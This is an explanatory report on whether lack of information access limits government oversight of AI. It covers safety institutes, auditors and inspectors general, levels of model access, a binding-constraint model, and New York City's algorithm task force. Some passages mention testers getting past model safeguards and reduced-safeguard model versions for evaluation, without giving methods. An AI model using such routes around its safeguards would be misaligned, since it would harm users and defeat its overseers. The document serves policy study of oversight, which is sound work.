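# Information access as a limit on government oversight of AI

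## Oversight bodies, the kinds of access they need, and how to tell which shortage binds

In government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), public bodies examine how agencies and companies build and use AI. Some look at automated decision systems, which are software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as risk scores or algorithms that assign children to schools. Others look at the general-purpose models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Oversight bodies range from committees that can only give advice to regulators that can impose fines.

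An oversight body may achieve little for several reasons. It may have too few people, or its people may lack the technical skill to understand what they are looking at. It may lack the authority to make anyone act on its findings. Or it may lack information access, meaning that nobody has shown it the systems, records or models it has to judge. A government that misjudges the cause will fund the wrong remedy, for instance by hiring engineers who then have nothing to examine.

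### Five kinds of body

An advisory task force is a temporary group that studies a problem and recommends policy. New York City convened one in 2018, under Local Law 49, to study the automated decision systems used by city agencies. All 20 members, including the three chairs, volunteered on top of their regular jobs (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The task force had to give recommendations to the mayor and the speaker of the city council, and the statute dissolved it 60 days after it did so. The statute did not require agencies to follow the recommendations, and it did not require anyone to disclose information if doing so would reveal proprietary material or interfere with law enforcement.

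An inspector general is an independent official inside government with a legal mandate to investigate an agency and obtain its records. The Congressional Research Service, in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), counted 70 of them in the US federal government as of July 2026. Each generally examines one agency, though the mandate can extend to contractors and grantees, which matters when an agency buys its software. The U.S. Code entitles inspectors general to "timely access to all records" relating to the agency's programs. They can subpoena outsiders and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. They must use other procedures to get information from federal agencies, and if an agency unreasonably refuses, they report the refusal to the head of the establishment involved. Inspectors general report their findings to the agency head and to Congress. By law, the agency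 head has six months to decide what to do about each audit recommendation, but need not agree with it.

A public audit office does similar work across a whole government, usually for its parliament. Such offices are still learning to audit algorithms. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an INTOSAI Journal article for public auditors, describes a guide that the Norwegian office produced with its counterparts in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom because so little guidance existed. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and addressed recommendations to ministers and Parliament. Six failed its basic requirements, according to its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The state secretary responsible for digitisation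 acted at once. The police and the migration service responded in a way the court called particularly worrying, and its recourse was to say so publicly and urge the responsible minister to press them.

AI safety institutes are newer government bodies that examine companies by testing their advanced AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before their release and has made voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer has no legal duty to give access and can stop giving it. An institute that relies on such an agreement can tell the developer what it found and advise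 its own government, but the developer decides whether to delay or change the model.

A regulator enforces a law, and in AI that law mostly binds companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess those risks, test for dangerous capabilities and probe the model with hostile inputs. A regulator can begin with a request for information, which is a formal written demand for documents or answers. Unlike a safety institute, it has compulsory power, a legal right to demand information or access, with a penalty for refusal. It can also issue orders or fines based on what it finds.

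### A ladder of access

Information access comes in degrees, and the most basic is a list of the systems in use. Governments often lack even this. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The public Algorithm Register contained 5% of them, so an oversight body that relied on it would have known of about 22. The auditors also concluded that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which is a further flaw in lists that agencies compile themselves.

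Documents and contracts show what a system is for, who built it and who is responsible for it. An auditor can discover gaps in responsibility by asking for the outsourcing agreement. Two of the Dutch organisations in the 2022 audit, for example, had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what.

Data and logs record what a system did, whereas paperwork describes how its owners intend it to work. One audit found that the Dutch police had not checked for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecast where and when incidents were likely. To check for bias, an auditor would need the forecasts and the crime records behind them. Logs also show who accessed a system. In the same audit, six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

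With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, the tester might ask a chatbot several hundred virology questions and count the correct answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents this as the minimum for an informative audit, since the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system being tested. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

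If the chatbot declines to answer the virology questions, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing because it was trained to. Testing a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals and filters weakened or removed, resolves much of this uncertainty. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists such a "helpful-only" model under black-box access, because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. It should be a separate level of access here, because the developer has to provide something that the public never gets.

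White-box access lets the tester inspect or alter the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input). A tester can search the activations for a pattern that accompanies false statements, or retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. Grey-box access is a partial version of this, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer. With those probabilities, the tester can estimate how often the model would answer a question correctly without asking it hundreds of times.

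The highest level of access consists of internal records and staff interviews. Testing cannot reveal whether managers read a warning and released the model anyway, but an inspector general can question employees about it under oath. Outsiders who examine a company usually get less. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That yes-or-no assurance reveals much less than full test reports and transcripts, which their paper places at the comprehensive end of disclosure.

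The rungs are ordered for convenience, and researchers group them differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) class helpful-only models with source code, logs and organisational records as "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in a Google-supported study of private evaluators that excludes government regulators. The technical categories also apply to public bodies, although their bargaining position differs from that of private evaluators. A body also doesn't need to obtain the kinds of access in order. An inspector general may read every email about a benefits algorithm and have no use for its weights, while a safety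 institute may test a reduced-safeguard model without seeing any contracts.

The timing of access matters as well as its depth. A body that first sees a model on release day cannot influence the decision to release it. Even pre-deployment testing may come late if the company's staff already use the model in their work, a practice known as internal deployment. But if a body tests early, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the testers saw.

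The length of access also matters. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If access continues after release, others can replicate a result on the same version of the model.

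Finally, a body may learn something it cannot publish. The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to post a recommendation for corrective action online within three days of submitting the final version to the agency head, but it does not let them reveal what other laws keep secret. Companies commonly use non-disclosure agreements, which may keep testers from telling legislators much of what they learn.

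### What makes a shortage the binding one

The idea of a binding constraint comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that a poor country look for the obstacle that most holds back its growth rather than work through a long list of reforms. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, point to Ghana, where years of schooling rose after 1970 while income per person stagnated. More education does little for growth if, say, nobody can finance the firms that would employ the graduates. Santos and Hani therefore insist that one must compare a factor with the others to judge whether it is the binding constraint.

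Applied to oversight, a constraint binds if relieving it would improve the result while relieving the others would not. The simplest model scores a body from 0 to 10 on access, skill and authority, counting staff numbers under skill, and sets the quality of its oversight equal to the lowest score:

quality = min(access, skill, authority)

Take a body with access 2, skill 6 and authority 5.

| Change | Access | Skill | Authority | Quality |
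|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Raise skill to 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Raise access to 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Raise access to 7 and authority to 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Better staff do not improve the result, because they still cannot see what they need. Better access raises the result to 5, where authority becomes the binding constraint, and further access does not help until the body gets stronger powers. Whether access is the binding constraint therefore depends on the body and can change over time.

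The model wrongly treats the three scores as independent. Skill and power can both increase access, because a skilled body asks better questions and a powerful one can get them answered. Suppose every two extra points of skill give the body one more point of access. Raising skill from 6 to 8 then raises access from 2 to 3, which improves quality. An observer who saw results improve after a round of hiring might conclude that skill had been the problem, although the new staff helped only by obtaining more information.

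Two shortages can also tie. If access and skill are both at 2, raising either one alone achieves nothing, so by the definition neither binds. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reports an objection by Aghion and Durlauf that growth diagnostics cannot handle a factor for which both supply and demand are missing. An oversight body with no logs, and no staff who would think to request them, is in that situation. Lippolis also reports that the economist Rodriguez asked why remove one constraint entirely when it is possible to halve two. The inventors of growth diagnostics often recommend working on several constraints at once.

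In *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) explain how to diagnose a binding constraint, and Lippolis summarises the signs they look for. The following signs, adapted to oversight, would show that access is the binding constraint.

- A little more access would be worth a lot. In the example above, one extra point of access adds a point of quality, and one extra point of skill adds none.
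- When access changes, results change with it.
- Bodies go to some trouble to get around the shortage, for instance by buying a commercial subscription to a model that they cannot obtain from its developer.
- Bodies whose task needs little inside information do better than the rest.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner frame the diagnosis in terms of Bayes' rule, under which a symptom counts as evidence only to the extent that it is more common when the constraint binds than when it does not. Complaints about access are weak evidence by this standard, because a body that failed through its own incompetence might also blame missing records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that access binds. If 90% of bodies that failed for lack of access complain about it, but so do 70% of bodies that failed for other reasons, a complaint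 raises the probability to only about 56%. It is stronger evidence when a body fails without information and succeeds once it has it. If that happens in 60% of the cases where access was binding and 10% of the others, it raises the probability from 50% to about 86%.

A before-and-after case of that kind is therefore stronger evidence than complaints about access, provided that little else changed in between. This condition is hard to meet, because a law that opens the records may also bring a budget and a power to impose penalties, and staff learn with time. Comparing similar bodies that differ mainly in access avoids some of these problems but raises another, because agencies with little to hide may be more willing to open their files. If a body has the records and still changes nothing, it lacks something other than access. The Dutch audit of 2022 is a possible example, since the auditors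 saw enough to identify failings at the police and the migration service, but it was unclear whether either would act on them.

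## Four views of what holds oversight back

People who work on AI oversight disagree about what most limits it. Some say that oversight bodies lack information and want the law to compel agencies and companies to supply it. Others reply that cooperation brings in more information, and sooner, than compulsion would. A third view is that a shortage of staff, skill, independence or authority will limit oversight before a shortage of information does, and a fourth is that access is itself a risk and governments should ration it. Few people hold only one of these views, because an oversight body can lack both records and powers.

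### Information is missing and the law must compel it

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, served on New York City's task force. When the task force's report came out in 2019, she said it "could have been written without a task force convened". According to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), she accused the city of stonewalling members who asked for basic information on how its agencies used algorithms. City Hall answered that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus" on its recommendations. Both accounts could be true, because members can agree on general recommendations without having seen any of the systems.

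Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, argued that any body reviewing automated decision systems "must have investigatory authority" to obtain the relevant information. The task force she discussed had to advise one city, so it needed to know which systems that city was using. The agencies with this information could decide what to share, and many resisted or gave selective information about a single system. She therefore wanted the authority to cover every existing system, without special exemptions. She did not expect a task force to study them all, but she thought it should choose its own representative sample. An agency that picks the examples also limits what the reviewers can find.

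Companies that sell software to governments hold much of the information. In its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), the AI Now Institute complained that vendors block scrutiny with "broad proprietary claims", although there is often no evidence that an inspection would harm them competitively. It cited an Idaho law that bars vendors of pretrial risk assessments from claiming trade secrecy.

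The same compilation includes testimony from Ángel Díaz, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The center had sued the New York Police Department (NYPD) for records on its crime-forecasting software and won, yet Díaz said "we still do not have a full understanding of how it works". He wanted a law requiring the police to publish a list of their surveillance tools. In 2020 the city passed a law requiring the police to report on such tools. The center's *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024) said police non-compliance had left the law "toothless" and called for amendments to strengthen it.

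The case for compelling disclosure is hard to test because its supporters can always say that a failed law was too weak. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify what a strong enough law would contain, such as deadlines, penalties and a court that acts quickly.

Legislators now make similar arguments about frontier models. At a hearing in July 2026, the British MP Charlie Maynard objected that AISI has "no statutory authority to force large tech companies" to hand over models before release, and called the country "entirely reliant on the good graces of the Americans" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). In May 2026, another MP, Anneliese Dodds, asked in the Commons whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She noted that AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than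 3 million sexualised images, Westminster Brief reports. In the United States, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal standards backed by "continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Oversight itself can also be secret. An executive order of June 2026 lets the US government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) reported that when the administration finished the framework for these reviews, it did not disclose the contents. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, said that if companies are building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". A law that compelled developers to inform the government would not meet her objection unless it also required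 the government to make some information public.

### Cooperation gets more than compulsion

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain sees models before release because of "capability, not statute". He said he knew of no country, "certainly outside the United States", that gets this access by law. He also said Britain is the only country besides the United States that tests closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. None of these companies is incorporated in the UK or trains its models there, which limits what a British law could achieve. He asked why the country should replace a method that works with an unproven one.

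Developers give testers access because they get something in return. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its testing is meant to inform governments and to help developers make their systems more secure. If its testers find a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness, so it has a reason to help them look. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards that an ordinary user would have to guess at.

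A regulator that found the same weakness might open a case against the company, so a cautious company would give it only what the law requires. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to request documents and evaluate models, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give it access "because it is a regulator". A reluctant company might still give a regulator more than it would give a body with no powers and little to offer.

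American officials also favour agreements. Chris Fall, director of CAISI, announced new ones with developers in May 2026, saying that "expanded industry collaborations help us scale our work in the public interest". According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research. A law aimed at a model's release might secure the pre-release tests but leave out the joint research.

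Defenders of voluntary testing distinguish it from self-regulation. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under his arrangement, public employees test the AI models, but companies decide whether to submit them.

Maynard questioned the value of such access. He said AISI had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. His comparison between countries also has a weakness, because a country that has never required access by law provides no evidence of what such a law would achieve. The comparison does show that governments can get early access without a law,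 which refutes the strongest claims for compulsion.

Companies may also cooperate because they expect something worse if they don't. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at leading AI companies describe a need to work with the US government "to avoid more draconian steps". If that is their motive, some of the cooperation that officials credit to partnership comes from the threat of compulsion. An oversight body might then get the best access while a law is possible but not yet passed, and lose some of that access if legislators ruled out a law.

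Narayan has not ruled out a statutory footing. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in October 2025 he answered a written question about mandatory testing by describing AISI's "voluntary collaboration" with developers. By July 2026 he had told the committee that a statutory footing might at some point be "a helpful improvement". In August he told the Reuters journalist Paul Sandle that Britain would look at regulation if it became the better way to protect the public, and that he cared about outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". His dispute with Maynard is therefore partly an empirical one about which method gets more from companies based outside Britain.

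If his argument is right, then in the model that scores access, skill and authority, hiring can relieve a shortage of access. Information would still be the binding constraint, but the government would address it by funding hiring rather than by passing a law.

### Staff, skill and authority run out first

In a report, the legal research institute LawAI (2026) argued that major governance bodies "remain understaffed and under-resourced". It noted that Meta had reportedly offered one AI researcher a pay package of €190 million. CAISI, the European AI Office and AISI each had a smaller annual budget than that, and CAISI's, at roughly $10 million, was about a twentieth of it. The comparison shows how hard it is for governments to compete for the most sought-after people. But staffing is the binding constraint only if these bodies already have more information than they can use, which the comparison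 doesn't show.

A government can also lose expertise faster than it gains it. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the head of policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director planned to leave, "further depleting the Trump administration of technical expertise". The office helps set US policy on access to new models.

Independence is a separate problem that better access to models would not solve. Fall became director of CAISI after his predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, left within four days, reportedly forced out. Whatever the reason, a director who can lose the job that quickly has cause to consider how the administration will receive an unwelcome finding.

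The strongest argument is that overseers lack authority. The blogger oliritchie objects in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if AISI found a serious risk, "it has no powers to respond". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found its work disconnected from regulatory action. The group wants a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and step in when a model causes harm.

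According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, but that Anthropic released the model "regardless". The speaker concluded that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient". On this account, the testers had the information they needed but lacked the power to act on it. The example would be less convincing if Anthropic had fixed the most serious weaknesses before release.

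Proposals to give AISI statutory powers often combine a right to examine a model with a right to delay or block it. Someone who thinks information is the obstacle has reason to support the right to examine, while the Lords example supports a right to block. Dodds's point about Grok does not clearly support either right, because it does not establish whether the testers missed the problem or saw it and could do nothing.

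Narayan concedes the lack of authority, telling the committee, "We cannot stop those models." But he doubted that stopping them would help much, since capable Chinese models also spread and British law does not reach their developers. He wants AISI's findings to help the security services and the National Cyber Security Centre protect critical infrastructure. A warning that a model can break into a certain kind of network is useful to the people who run those networks, even if the developer ignores it. The value of authority depends on the risk, because defenders can repair software in advance but have fewer ways to prepare for a model that gives harmful advice to children.

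People who want the law to require disclosure share many of these worries. Whittaker criticised the task force's proposals for creating an office with "very little authority". Richardson wanted public money to hire independent experts, and a permanent body to enforce the rules against city agencies. The Brennan Center pointed out that the NYPD had accepted only one of 15 recommendations from its inspector general in 2022. The inspector general had seen enough to make those recommendations, which suggests that lack of information was not the only problem.

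### Access is a risk and governments should ration it

New York City's original 2017 bill would have required agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms. According to InfoQ (2018), some policy experts warned that this could create security risks or help people game the benefits system, and technology companies worried about exposing proprietary information. The city council dropped the requirement and created the task force instead. NYPD officials had opposed a separate bill on surveillance technology, saying it would "help criminals and terrorists". Richardson, who reports the remark, says they misdescribed the bill.

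Each of these warnings has some basis. A benefits claimant who knows the exact fraud threshold can stay just below it. Records that would let an auditor check a risk score for bias may also contain the names and histories of the people scored. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

But most of the New York warnings were about publication. An inspector can read source code in a locked room without revealing the threshold to fraudsters. So although the risk of gaming is a good reason not to publish the code, it does little to justify withholding it from an oversight body that can keep it confidential. This argument is weaker for model weights, because an oversight body that held a copy would be another place from which they could be stolen.

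Developers restrict access to their own models for similar reasons. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI could still test it, so a restricted release need not exclude outside testers. RUSI criticises how companies and governments restrict access but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different people different levels of access. A developer can vet experts and control where they work, then trust some of them with versions that have fewer safeguards.

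The United States has extended the argument to its allies. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", citing national security. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. It wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a coherent reason for delay, because each additional organisation holding a model that can find unknown software flaws could leak it, and a leak is most dangerous before anyone has repaired the flaws.

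A senior official gave another reason: "Because they're American companies" (quoted from Politico in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Unlike a delay for repairs, a claim based on nationality has no natural end. Anthropic, which had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, said it was working with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". By October the administration had reportedly withdrawn the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

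RUSI's main objection is that outsiders cannot judge whether access is rationed soundly. The executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and how anyone denied access can appeal. These questions also apply to companies that choose who may examine their own models.

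Rationing also exposes a gap in the scoring model, which treats access as free. Suppose each point of access costs 0.3 points in leaks and other harm, a number invented for illustration:

net value = min(access, skill, authority) − 0.3 × access

For a body with skill 6 and authority 5, raising access from 2 to 5 lifts the net value from 1.4 to 3.5. Raising access again to 7 lowers the value to 2.9, because the body lacks the authority to use the extra information and the risk keeps growing. The case for rationing access is therefore strongest where a body is already short of staff or powers. Where access is the lowest of the three scores, the same reasoning favours increasing it, unless each extra point adds a very large risk.

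### Where the views part

Five questions separate these positions, and the record of actual oversight bodies can help to answer them.

1. Do bodies without powers get the information they need? Whittaker's experience suggests that they don't, and Narayan's that they can. The two cases differ in what the body had to offer. AISI can find a company's security flaws, while New York's agencies had little to gain from letting the task force see their systems.

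2. Does a legal right deliver the information? The Brennan Center won its lawsuit and then waited almost a year for the police to produce some of the records. If delays of that kind are normal, a right to information may be worth little to a body that has to judge a model before its release.

3. Do agreements hold under pressure? Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that its researchers told MPs in July not to count on it continuing. The White House made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic two months later.

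4. How deep must access go, and can developers and agencies give it safely? RUSI finds no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access means, and expects evaluators to need more as models become more sophisticated. If testers can work on a model without being able to copy it, much of the case for rationing falls away. If they cannot, deeper testing will always carry some risk of theft.

5. Does information change anything once it arrives? Changing a developer's decision is only one kind of result, and on Narayan's argument a finding also counts if it leads a hospital or a power company to repair its software in time.

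## New York City's algorithm task force and other bodies without power to demand records

New York City's algorithm task force worked from May 2018 to November 2019 and could only request information. For most of that time, the city did not identify a single automated decision system to its members. The case raises the questions of whether an oversight body gets the information it needs without the power to demand it, and whether a lack of information was this task force's main problem.

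### How a disclosure bill became a task force

James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced the original bill in August 2017. Residents had been asking him about decisions that agencies made with software, and he could not answer their questions. His bill would have required agencies to publish their source code and let members of the public test the systems. It covered algorithms that agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. At a crowded hearing that October, most speakers supported the bill, but city officials doubted that it was feasible.

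Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* describes a compromise that the council considered that autumn. One draft required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose and the decisions it helped to make. It also required the mayor to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of what prevented its release, and it created a task force. By 7 December, negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement and kept only the task force. The council passed that version 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

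The council had therefore considered and dropped a clause that would have produced the list the task force later spent months requesting. Richardson adds that no city official said at the time that listing the systems would be outside the task force's remit, so its members had some reason to expect a list.

### What the law let the task force demand

Local Law 49 asked for recommendations on six matters:

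- which systems should be subject to new procedures
- how a person could get an explanation of a decision
- how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, age or other protected status
- what to do when such a system harmed someone
- how to inform the public about each system
- whether the city could archive its systems and their data.

The law did not require agencies to answer the task force's questions. It gave the task force no subpoena power, set no deadline for handing over documents and imposed no penalty for refusing. The mayor, or someone he designated, appointed the members and the chair. The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints.

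One clause let the mayor or the chair keep people out of meetings that might involve proprietary material or details of police investigations. The clause would have had little purpose unless the council expected some members to see such material. Agencies could therefore show sensitive systems to some members in a closed meeting, but were not required to.

### Eighteen months of requests

Nine of the 20 people listed in the final report worked for the city, including all three chairs, who came from the Mayor's Office of Operations, the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics and the Commission on Human Rights. The other six represented agencies such as the police and the Department of Education, which used the kinds of systems the task force was studying. Whittaker was one of the 11 outsiders, along with the computer scientists Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas.

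Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who attended the task force in 2018 on behalf of a Muslim civil rights organisation, later told the council that city staff set the agendas. *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (Cahn and O'Sullivan, 2019) also describes a private foundation that had no official place on the task force but wrote policy documents for members to ratify. Members complained, and the city phased out the foundation's role.

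The task force spent much of its first year debating what "automated decision system" meant. The law defined it as any computerised implementation of an algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". Officials, who wanted to concentrate on algorithms and advanced machine learning, objected that this would bring in "every calculator and Excel document", as Cahn recalled in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Whittaker and other outside members defended the broad definition because what matters is how an agency uses a tool. A spreadsheet formula, for example, can decide who receives a benefit.

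The officials were right that an inventory of every spreadsheet in city government would be of little use. But members had also asked for examples, and the officials did not need a precise definition to describe a system that plainly qualified, such as the algorithm that assigns children to high schools.

Some members designed "ADS Cards" to collect the information in a standard form. The people who built or ran a system were to fill in specific details about it. The city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons that *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) called unclear.

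Stoyanovich and Barocas testified on 4 April 2019, at a council hearing on the task force's progress. They said that almost 11 months after the mayor had announced the group, "the City has not identified even a single system." Only the day before, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples, without giving a date. It had previously cited privacy and security as reasons for withholding information. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns could justify withholding some details, but said that task force members could not weigh them without knowing what a system did and what harm the city feared from disclosure.

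The lead chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the same hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list for the task force or the public, and would instead develop criteria for what counted as a system. The chairs had also said that compiling a list would be too exhaustive, according to a press article reposted by Low (2019). City & State's *Automated Decision Systems under study* (2019) reports that Thamkittikasem attributed the delay in agreeing on a definition to the diversity of the task force's members.

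Providing a sample would have taken much less work than compiling a full list, which would certainly have taken some. Cahn claims that the city already had "model cards" for dozens of systems, which describe a model's intended use, training data and performance. If so, the city could easily have shared them. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had "completely misrepresented the facts of the process" and had represented his employer at only three of several dozen meetings and events, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). The claim about model cards remains disputed, but two sitting members had independently testified that they had received no examples.

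Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to press the city for information and, if that failed, to amend the law to give task force members legal authority to demand it. In *Open Algorithms Law*, Haven and Selbst (2019) also wanted the council to ensure access to details of the systems that specific agencies used. Peter Koo, who by then chaired the technology committee, sent written questions to the task force's chair and received a reply in May. The law, as the task force reprinted it in November, still gave members no power to demand information.

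A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own chart of systems in use, compiled from press reports and public documents. This workaround suggests that access was limited, and the chart could include only what journalists, litigants and agencies had already made public. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, warned in comments collected by the institute that the police entries were probably incomplete because the department routinely concealed such systems.

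At the first public forum, on 30 April, members confirmed that they still had no list, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), the privacy group that Cahn founded. At the second forum, in May, the chairs presented a checklist for deciding whether a tool counted as an automated decision system. Some members said in front of the audience that they had not agreed to it.

The city eventually showed the task force four example systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after members worked out a procedure for legal review. A city spokeswoman later cited these examples in defence of the process. The task force's final report names the four departments but does not describe the systems. The journalist Todd Feathers filed a public records request for the briefing materials that agencies had given the task force. According to his *NYC ADS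 Task Force briefing documents*, an answer was due in April 2021, but the city later estimated that it would finish in May 2024.

### The official report and the shadow report

In its November 2019 report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force recommended a central office to guide agencies in their use of algorithms. It had collected more than 400 proposals from members, experts and the public, but its members disagreed about how specific the recommendations should be and whether the new office should have enforcement powers. The task force published only what every member could accept and acknowledged that this sometimes meant choosing a more general recommendation over a specific one.

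*Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report, followed two weeks later. A shadow report is an account by outside groups of a process that a government has also reported on. Contributors from the AI Now Institute, the Brennan Center, the Legal Defense Fund and other organisations wrote this one before seeing the official version. The two reports discussed many of the same issues.

| Question | Official report | Shadow report |
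|---|---|---|
| What should agencies disclose? | Information on their "highest-priority" systems, under guidelines still to be written and where the law permits | A public archive of systems, including those exempt from the rules and the reasons, with a way for the public to challenge exemptions |
| How should people get explanations? | Through existing channels and a new online portal | From the agency within 20 days, or five business days for urgent matters such as benefits |
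| How should agencies test for unequal effects? | With methods that the central office would develop | Against a standard suited to each system, such as a numerical limit on differences between groups |
| What if a system causes harm? | Officials meet and draw up a plan | The agency stops using it at once if it has a comparable manual process |

The outside groups had no right to agency records either, but their recommendations were more specific than the task force's. Several of them, including the 20-day limit, had already appeared in a letter that a coalition of advocates and researchers sent to the task force in August 2018. The task force therefore had detailed proposals from its first months, so missing information cannot fully explain why its own recommendations were so general.

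The lack of data explains why neither report could establish whether a particular city algorithm treated people unfairly. For example, city law required the education department to publish the demographics of the students enrolled in each high school. But as the AI Now Institute pointed out, enrolment figures do not show who applied to a school and failed to get in. To learn whether the admissions algorithm contributed to segregation, an investigator would need the choices students submitted and the matches the algorithm produced. The task force members could not have answered that question without this data, even if they had agreed with one another.

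### What held the task force back

The long dispute over the definition resulted partly from the missing information. Members had no real systems to examine, so they argued about hypothetical spreadsheets. With 20 real systems, they could have checked which ones each proposed definition included and argued about the difficult cases.

A lack of political will is the most likely reason the task force never got the information. Thamkittikasem ran the mayor's operations office and a second chair, Kelly Jin, was the city's chief analytics officer, so both were well placed to ask agencies which algorithms they used. The law covered only agencies run by the mayor's appointees, whom the mayor could have told to cooperate.

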